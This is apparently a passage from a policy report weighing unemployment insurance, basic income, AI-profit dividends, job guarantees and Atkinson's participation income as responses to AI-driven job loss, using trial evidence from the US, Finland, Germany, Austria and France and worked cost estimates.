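Evidence from places that took benefits away weakens Gramm and Solon's argument more. Neither the early end of pandemic benefits in some American states nor Belgium's new time limit on unemployment benefits moved many people into work.

Their argument about the higher weekly rate, which would also apply in good years, is stronger. Cohen and Ganong's estimate implies that raising the average replacement rate from 43.5 to 75 per cent would lengthen time out of work by about a fifth, if the estimate holds for so large a change. The mixed record of Trade Adjustment Assistance also gives some support to the complaint about past programmes.

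The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for improving general insurance and doing nothing more. It points out that industrial robots caused no mass unemployment between 1990 and 2007, and that nobody knows which workers AI will affect. It cites James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross's research on American telephone operators, whose jobs were automated from the 1920s. Young women who would once have become operators found other work, but existing operators suffered.

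The case of the telephone operators strongly supports better unemployment insurance. During their long transition, the economy recovered but some individuals did not, and a benefit for any displaced worker would have reached them without an investigation into whether automation had eliminated their jobs. Brollo's study of robots also supports better insurance, since higher benefits protected workers' earnings in their next jobs. The Argument is less convincing when it doubts that AI caused the fall in young people's employment because the fall began as soon as ChatGPT appeared. The timing is a reason for doubt, but the shortfall was still growing in 2026, when employers were using AI far more. If AI is responsible, insurance based on past wages is the wrong tool for many of the young people affected.

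Maria Monroe of Equitable Growth accepts that unemployment insurance needs repair, but argues that widespread displacement would also require other policies. She points to low take-up, partial wage replacement and short time limits. Those are mostly faults of the American system rather than of unemployment insurance in general, and Wyden's bill addresses each of them. Her evidence shows only that present insurance is inadequate, which The Argument would not dispute.

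A better reason to agree with Monroe is that if jobs stayed scarce, a repaired system would cost much more and still leave some people with neither benefits nor a job. In the earlier example of a fund facing about 14 per cent unemployment, paying 75 per cent of old wages for 78 weeks would cost around 10 per cent of all wages, compared with 3.4 per cent for paying half of old wages for 26 weeks. About a fifth of claimants would still use up their benefits before finding a job. If there were permanently too few jobs, another extension would only delay when their benefits ran out.

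Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now, and that is right for most of the repairs. Dynan and colleagues argue that policies which work in several scenarios are especially valuable. Easier entry rules, a 26-week minimum and triggers that stay on would have helped people in the recessions of 2008 and 2020, and they would help in a long transition whether or not AI caused it. A 75 per cent replacement rate and a benefit that depends on proving AI's role would not work across scenarios in this way.

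## Income or work without a previous job: basic income, dividends and job guarantees

Even a reformed unemployment insurance system mostly pays people who have had a job, and it stops paying on the assumption that they will find another. A basic income, a dividend from capital or a guaranteed job doesn't depend on having worked before or on being likely to find new work. Any of them could go to a graduate who can't find a first job or a payroll clerk who will never work in payroll again.

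### What a basic income would cost

A basic income is a regular cash payment to every adult, with no means test or work requirement. At $1,000 a month for 270 million American adults, it would cost $3.24 trillion a year, about a tenth of national output. Sperling, in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, puts the annual cost of former presidential candidate Andrew Yang's plan at over $3 trillion and that of a plan from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at about $3.6 trillion.

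These are gross costs. Most people would receive the money and pay some or all of it back in tax, so the net cost, the amount that moves from some people to others, is much smaller. If adults' income before benefits totals $21.6 trillion, two thirds of output, a new flat tax on that income would need a rate of 15 per cent to cover the gross cost (3.24 ÷ 21.6). The table divides adults into five groups of 54 million, with invented incomes that add up to the total.

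| Group | Average income | Basic income | Extra tax | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | $5,000 | $12,000 | $750 | +$11,250 |
| Second fifth | $25,000 | $12,000 | $3,750 | +$8,250 |
| Middle fifth | $50,000 | $12,000 | $7,500 | +$4,500 |
| Fourth fifth | $85,000 | $12,000 | $12,750 | −$750 |
| Richest fifth | $235,000 | $12,000 | $35,250 | −$23,250 |

The three groups that gain receive about $1.3 trillion more than they pay, which is 40 per cent of the gross cost and 4 per cent of output.

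Supporters of a basic income tend to quote its net cost and opponents its gross cost, and both figures matter. The net cost measures how much income the policy redistributes, but the tax rate on each extra dollar people earn depends on the gross cost. Someone who now loses 30 cents of each additional dollar to tax would lose 45.

Abolishing other benefits would not save much. Food aid and ordinary unemployment insurance together cost roughly $140 billion in a normal year, less than a twentieth of the gross bill. The payroll clerk would also be worse off without her insurance, which pays half her old wage, or about $2,170 a month.

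Lasting job scarcity would hardly change the calculation. If automation eliminated all the earnings of the second group and the richest fifth received the same amount as profit, the gross cost and the tax rate would stay the same, and the net cost would rise only from $1.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion. By contrast, the cost of an insurance fund without time limits rises faster than unemployment. The stable cost of a basic income is the best financial argument for it in that scenario, provided the government can tax the people who receive the profits.

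### What happened in the trials

Three recent trials tested whether people work less when they receive regular cash.

| Trial | Recipients | Comparison group | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, United States | 1,000 | 2,000 people who got $50 a month | $1,000 a month for three years | Share in the labour market down 3.9 points; 1 to 2 fewer hours a week |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 | Other people on the minimum unemployment benefit | €560 a month for two years | 1.5 more days in work in the first year and 6.6 in the second |
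| Germany, from 2021 | 107 | 1,580 | €1,200 a month for three years | No change in the share in work; about 1.3 fewer hours a week |

The American trial is the most informative about work. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied people aged 21 to 40 in Illinois and Texas, whose household income averaged about $29,900 before the trial. Nearly all of them answered the final survey. For each dollar they received, the recipients' households earned about 29 cents less, because both recipients and their partners worked fewer hours. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and the researchers could rule out a wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Their periods without work were 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's, which averaged 7.8 months.

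Finland tested something closer to an unemployment benefit without conditions. The government drew recipients at random from people on the minimum unemployment benefit, and nobody could refuse to take part (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen 2021, *Removing Welfare Traps*). The €560 payment roughly matched what recipients already received after tax, but they no longer had to look for work and kept the money if they found a job. Someone who took a job at €2,000 a month lost about 43 per cent of the wage to tax and reduced benefits, compared with 66 per cent under the normal rules.

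That large improvement in the reward for working had little effect on employment. In the first year, recipients worked an estimated 1.5 days more than the comparison group, which averaged 49 days, and the margin of error ran from 2.3 fewer days to 5.4 more. The second-year gain was clearer, but in January 2018 the government tightened the benefit rules, mostly for people outside the trial, so Verho and colleagues could not separate the trial's effect from that of the new rules. Dropping the job-search rules did no visible harm. Recipients kept attending employment programmes, probably because these paid a supplement.

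The German trial recruited single-person households aged 21 to 40 who were not unemployed. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, found that recipients were as likely to be in work as the comparison group, and that about 3 per cent more of them were in education or training. Hours fell slightly, but this could have been chance. With only 107 recipients, the researchers could rule out changes in employment of more than 5 percentage points in either direction, but could not rule out a fall as large as the American one. The trial is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that a basic income does not discourage work.

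Small samples are a common problem in this research. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 American pilots since 2017, of which 30 assigned people at random and published results on employment. Employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in these 30, but half of them had 151 or fewer recipients, and a typical pilot lost touch with more than a third of its participants. In the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, employment fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. The larger pilots deserve more weight, so a modest fall in work is the most likely effect of $1,000 a month in an economy like today's.

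We can learn little from these results about an economy that has run short of jobs. The recipients knew when the payments would end. A 30-year-old who leaves a career for three years of $1,000 a month will need a job again at 33, whereas someone promised the money for life may not, so the trials may understate how much a permanent income would reduce work. They could also overstate it, because a temporary payment gives people a reason to take time off while it lasts. Nobody in the trials paid the 15 per cent tax that would fund a national scheme, and the recipients were too few to affect wages or prices.

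The trials also measured whether people give up work they could have. When jobs are scarce, employers can fill their vacancies even if some people stop looking, so the drop in employment that counts against a basic income in the American trial would do the economy very little harm. A three-year trial cannot show what matters if jobs stay scarce: how people live on the payment for decades when nobody offers them work, and whether those with jobs keep paying for it.

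### Would a basic income change how much firms automate?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that sell to one another's workers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving. The worker then spends less, but all the firms share the lost sales, so each firm has a reason to automate more than is good for the firms as a group.

Suppose there are ten firms, and AI can do a $100 task for $30, which saves $70. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on these firms' products. Each automated task then reduces the firms' total sales by $35 (0.5 × 0.7 × $100), but the firm that automates loses only $3.50 of that. Suppose also that each further percentage point of a firm's tasks costs $1 more per task to automate than the one before. A firm acting alone automates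 66.5 per cent of its tasks, stopping when the extra cost equals the $70 saving minus its own $3.50 in lost sales. If all ten firms could agree to count the full $35, they would stop at 35 per cent and both their owners and their workers would be better off, but no firm gains by holding back alone.

A basic income doesn't change these numbers, because it adds the same amount to sales whether or not a firm automates. The firm still stops automating at 66.5 per cent. Payments aimed at displaced workers, such as severance pay or wage insurance, change them by reducing the sales lost with each automated task. If displaced workers recovered 60 per cent of their wages instead of 30, the loss would fall to $20 a task, and the best level of automation for the group would rise to 50 per cent.

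Firms acting alone would then automate 68 per cent of their tasks, slightly more than before, because each bears a smaller loss. Targeted payments therefore narrow the gap by making automation less damaging, but they do not slow it down. In the model, only a tax on each automated task ($31.50 in the first example) reduces automation to the level that is best for all firms.

The result depends on owners spending much less of their income on the firms' products than workers do. In a real economy, a central bank could make up some of the lost spending by cutting interest rates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they are not judging every kind of basic income, and they regard basic income as a useful addition to an automation tax. Their model is a good reason not to expect a basic income to save jobs, but not a reason to reject one as support for people who have lost them.

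### A dividend from AI profits

A dividend gives everyone an equal share of the income from capital. A government can fund it by taxing profits or by building up a public investment fund and paying out the returns. Under a variant called universal basic capital, people own the capital themselves.

Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, proposes a "digital dividend" (Ford School, *Stevenson*, 2026). Governments would tax the use of data and the exceptional profits of AI and digital companies, and return the money to the public as a regular payment. She argues that people are owed a share because these companies rely on data that everyone supplies and on centuries of public and private investment. The nearest precedent is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly share of the state's oil wealth.

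This argument helps justify making a nurse in a safe job pay to support former clerks, which cannot be justified as insurance. If the payment is a return on something they all own, the nurse and the clerks have the same claim to it. But the comparison with Alaska is imperfect, because the state owns its oil, while nobody has established what one person's data are worth, and many countries would be claiming a share of profits that companies earn abroad.

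Alaska's dividend is permanent and goes to nearly every resident, so evidence about it avoids two weaknesses of the trials. Bernhard and colleagues cite research that found no effect on employment but a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. The payment is small, though, at $1,606 in 2019, or about $134 a month.

To give every American adult $1,000 a month to live on, a fund that paid out 4 per cent of its value each year would need to hold $81 trillion, two and a half times annual US output. Even $100 a month would require $8.1 trillion. A dividend paid directly from taxes could start much sooner, but its size would be limited by the profits AI companies are already making.

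Growiec and colleagues explain why the source of the money could matter more over time. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. The paper cites American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for company shares. If wages become a smaller part of national income, income will be distributed more like company shares. A dividend linked to capital income would grow as this happened, whereas a fixed basic income would fall behind.

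A dividend therefore suits lasting job scarcity, as in the second tier of Marinescu's plan. It is much less useful in a long transition, because the clerk may lose her job years before profits are large enough to pay her a useful amount. If people were given shares they could sell, someone whose unemployment benefit had run out would probably sell them before then.

### Guaranteed jobs in Austria and France

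A job guarantee offers paid work to anyone who has been unemployed for long enough. The public employment service of Lower Austria tried this between October 2020 and March 2024 in Gramatneusiedl, a small municipality that includes the former factory village of Marienthal. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) describes the scheme, which was voluntary and open to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Participants trained for about eight weeks, and nobody turned down a job offer afterwards. Some took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most joined a social enterprise that carried out projects for the municipality. Everyone earned at least the minimum wage set by collective agreement.

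The researchers randomly assigned the first 62 participants to start either immediately or four months later. They also compared the municipality with a weighted average of similar towns, and its participants with long-term unemployed people in three of those towns. Long-term unemployment almost disappeared. Short-term unemployment would have risen if the new jobs had displaced existing ones, but it did not. Over three and a half years, eligible workers spent 555 more days in employment. Some of the increase came from ordinary work, since unsubsidised employment rose by 17 per cent and self-employment doubled. People who had recently lost a job also left unemployment faster than those in the comparison towns, so there was no sign that they waited for a guaranteed job.

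Lehner (2023) gives a budget of €7.4 million, or €29,841 per participant per year. Most participants would otherwise have drawn benefits, so the additional cost was lower. Kasy and Lehner estimate that the employment service's spending rose by 28 per cent at first, and that participants' extra income fully matched this increase. They also estimate that net costs fell after 18 months as people moved into unsubsidised jobs.

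These results are unusually good, but they come from a place with about 4,000 workers. Finding useful projects for 60 people is much easier than finding them for thousands in a city. Some participants could also move into ordinary jobs, which helped reduce the cost. WU Vienna reports that the European Union has provided €23 million for further pilots, which may show how well the idea works elsewhere.

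France has tried a job guarantee in many more places. Under its *Territoires zéro chômeur de longue durée* ("zero long-term unemployment areas") scheme, local committees look for useful work that no business is doing, such as repairs, recycling or help for elderly people. Non-profit firms then hire long-term unemployed people who choose to take part, on permanent contracts at the minimum wage. The Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan's *Vers une garantie d'emploi* (2025) counts 10 areas in the first phase, which began in 2016, and 83 in the second, which began in 2021. Full-time work at the minimum wage pays about €22,000 a year before tax, and public subsidies cover most of that.

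The scheme is becoming permanent, although CNRS's *Territoire zéro chômeur de longue durée* (2026) finds that constraints have weakened its most original features. One constraint is the national budget, which limits how many people the firms can hire, so someone who qualifies may have to wait. Because hiring depends on each year's budget, the scheme does not really guarantee a job.

The cost of a job guarantee rises with the number of people who need it, unlike the gross cost of a basic income. If automation left 10 per cent of America's 170 million workers without a job, employing them all at a cost of $40,000 each per year, including equipment and supervision, would cost the government $680 billion a year, or 2 per cent of output, before subtracting taxes and savings on benefits. That is about half the net cost of the basic income. If 30 per cent needed jobs, the guarantee would cost more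 than $2 trillion a year.

A job guarantee would also let employment offices test claimants by offering them work, as Beveridge wanted. It best suits a lasting shortage of jobs, and it can shorten the worst part of a long transition. It works poorly for recurring unemployment, because someone who finds a short job every few months never reaches the nine months without work needed to qualify.

### Atkinson's participation income

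The British economist Tony Atkinson proposed a middle course in *The Case for a Participation Income* (1996). Everyone who contributes to society in some way would receive the same payment. Paid work, looking for work, studying, caring for a child or an elderly relative, and regular volunteering would all count. People too old or too ill to do any of these would also qualify. Atkinson thought voters would accept this more readily than a payment to people who chose to do nothing.

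A participation income suits recurring unemployment well because a worker who alternates 12 weeks in a job with 8 weeks out would qualify throughout, as long as she spent the gaps looking for work, studying or caring for someone. It could also work if jobs stayed scarce, since people could qualify without an employer.

A participation income would not be much cheaper than a basic income. If nine in ten American adults qualified, the gross cost would fall only from $3.24 trillion to about $2.9 trillion, and officials would have to check what 270 million people were doing. Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton argue in *The Public Administration Case Against Participation Income* (2007) that strict checks are expensive and intrusive, while loose ones turn the scheme into a basic income with extra administration. Checks can also confuse people who qualify, as Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement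 did to many who already met it. A simple declaration with few checks would avoid most of this harm and might still satisfy voters who want some contribution in return.

### Is money enough?

The best-known study of what joblessness does to people took place in Marienthal itself, after the village's textile factory closed in the Great Depression and most of the residents lost their jobs. *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, reported that people had more free time than before but did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half, even though it had stopped charging for them. The researchers timed villagers walking down the main street and found that the men moved slowly and often stopped, while the women, who still had households to run, walked faster.

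Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides a wage: structure for the day, contact with other people, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. But families in Marienthal were also very poor, living on meagre relief that ran out for some. The study cannot show how much of their apathy came from idleness and how much from poverty.

Later research suggests that both matter. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, concludes that losing a job harms mental health and life satisfaction by more than the lost income explains. In a Danish study of plant closures, workers' death rate was 79 per cent higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11 per cent higher 20 years later, despite Denmark's generous welfare state. In an Australian study of unemployed people, however, financial strain was the strongest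 predictor of wellbeing. Jahoda's factors came second, and of these only status, structure and purpose made a measurable difference.

The clearest comparison of work and cash is *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), in which Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh paid work and others the same amount of money without work. Work improved their mental wellbeing considerably more than cash alone. These refugees had few other ways to fill their days, so the difference may be smaller in a rich country. The guaranteed jobs in Austria also gave participants more structure, social contact and purpose, but they raised incomes too, so the effect of the work itself is harder to isolate.

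The main evidence that people can be content without a job comes from retirees. More than 90 per cent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, and about 70 per cent of people who retire experience little change in wellbeing. Most of the exceptions had to stop working against their will. In a German study, unemployed people became markedly happier when they reached retirement age. Their income and daily routine hardly changed, but they were no longer expected to have a job.

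This suggests that much of the harm comes from lacking something that other people have and expect you to have. Office workers would feel that harm fully if automation put only them out of work, but expectations might change if it left a third of the population without jobs. British research finds that unemployment hurts people less when more of those around them are unemployed too.

Chan and colleagues conclude that a basic income would be valuable but "highly insufficient". That goes somewhat further than their evidence, which leaves out the basic income trials. *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that recipients in the German trial had better mental health and were more satisfied with their lives, and Kela's *Basic income experiment* (2020) reports better mental wellbeing among the Finnish recipients. In the American trial, the improvement disappeared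 after the first year. Most of the German recipients had jobs, however, so their results don't show that money can replace work.

Stevenson doubts that most Americans find meaning in their jobs, and notes that people in richer countries report less sense of purpose. A comparison between countries is weak evidence of how being laid off affects someone. But her view that people find purpose in their communities fits research on volunteering, which has found that as little as an hour or two a week benefits older adults. People may not need a full-time job to get much of what Jahoda described.

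### Sperling's case against a basic income

Gene Sperling, a former economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, rejects both basic income and basic capital. He argues that adopting either one means accepting the loss of work while much useful work goes undone. The United States has one school psychologist for every 1,127 pupils, and only about 1.5 million trained support workers for 8 to 16 million people with conditions such as autism or cerebral palsy. He would spend the gains from AI on millions of jobs in care, teaching and counselling. He also objects to paying everyone the same amount regardless of need, which he thinks does too little for the workers and towns that lose most.

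Sperling estimates that 20 million such jobs at $75,000 each would cost $1.5 trillion. He calculates that the government could add child payments, wage bonuses, and wage insurance or training for 50 million people a year, and still spend about $1 trillion less than on a basic income.

That comparison is unfair to the basic income because it uses the gross cost, which includes money that people would receive and then pay back. In the example above, the net cost of $1.3 trillion is less than the cost of the jobs alone. But Sperling's plan would also provide the work of 20 million carers and teachers, and it would need a smaller rise in taxes.

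The case for a basic income rests largely on its lack of conditions. Recipients do not have to prove why they lost a job, and officials do not have to decide which work is useful. The payment does not shrink when someone earns more or marries a person with a job, and it has no time limit. It also reaches freelance translators and parents at home with a disabled child, whom a full-time guaranteed job would not help. Most current systems of support for the unemployed lack these advantages.

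Sperling has the better case for a long transition. A displaced clerk needs far more than $1,000 a month for a limited time, and paying every employed person as well is an expensive way to help her. The same is broadly true of recurring joblessness. Over three 8-week gaps, a basic income would pay about $5,500, more than Florida's $3,300 but much less than the $12,500 or more under the 2025 federal bill. But the basic income would continue while she was working.

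If jobs stay scarce, neither approach is enough by itself. Sperling's plan depends on work that people will still prefer a human to do, and not every former accountant would make a good carer. A basic income of $12,000 a year would keep many people out of severe poverty, but a clerk who had earned $52,000 would lose more than three quarters of her income as well as her occupation. INET Oxford argues that the two policies serve different groups and can work together. Paying everyone a smaller amount and offering a paid job to anyone who wants one would leave out fewer people than either policy alone. A payment of $500 a month would have a gross cost of $1.62 trillion. Adding 17 million guaranteed jobs would bring the total to $2.3 trillion, well below the cost of paying everyone $1,000 a month.
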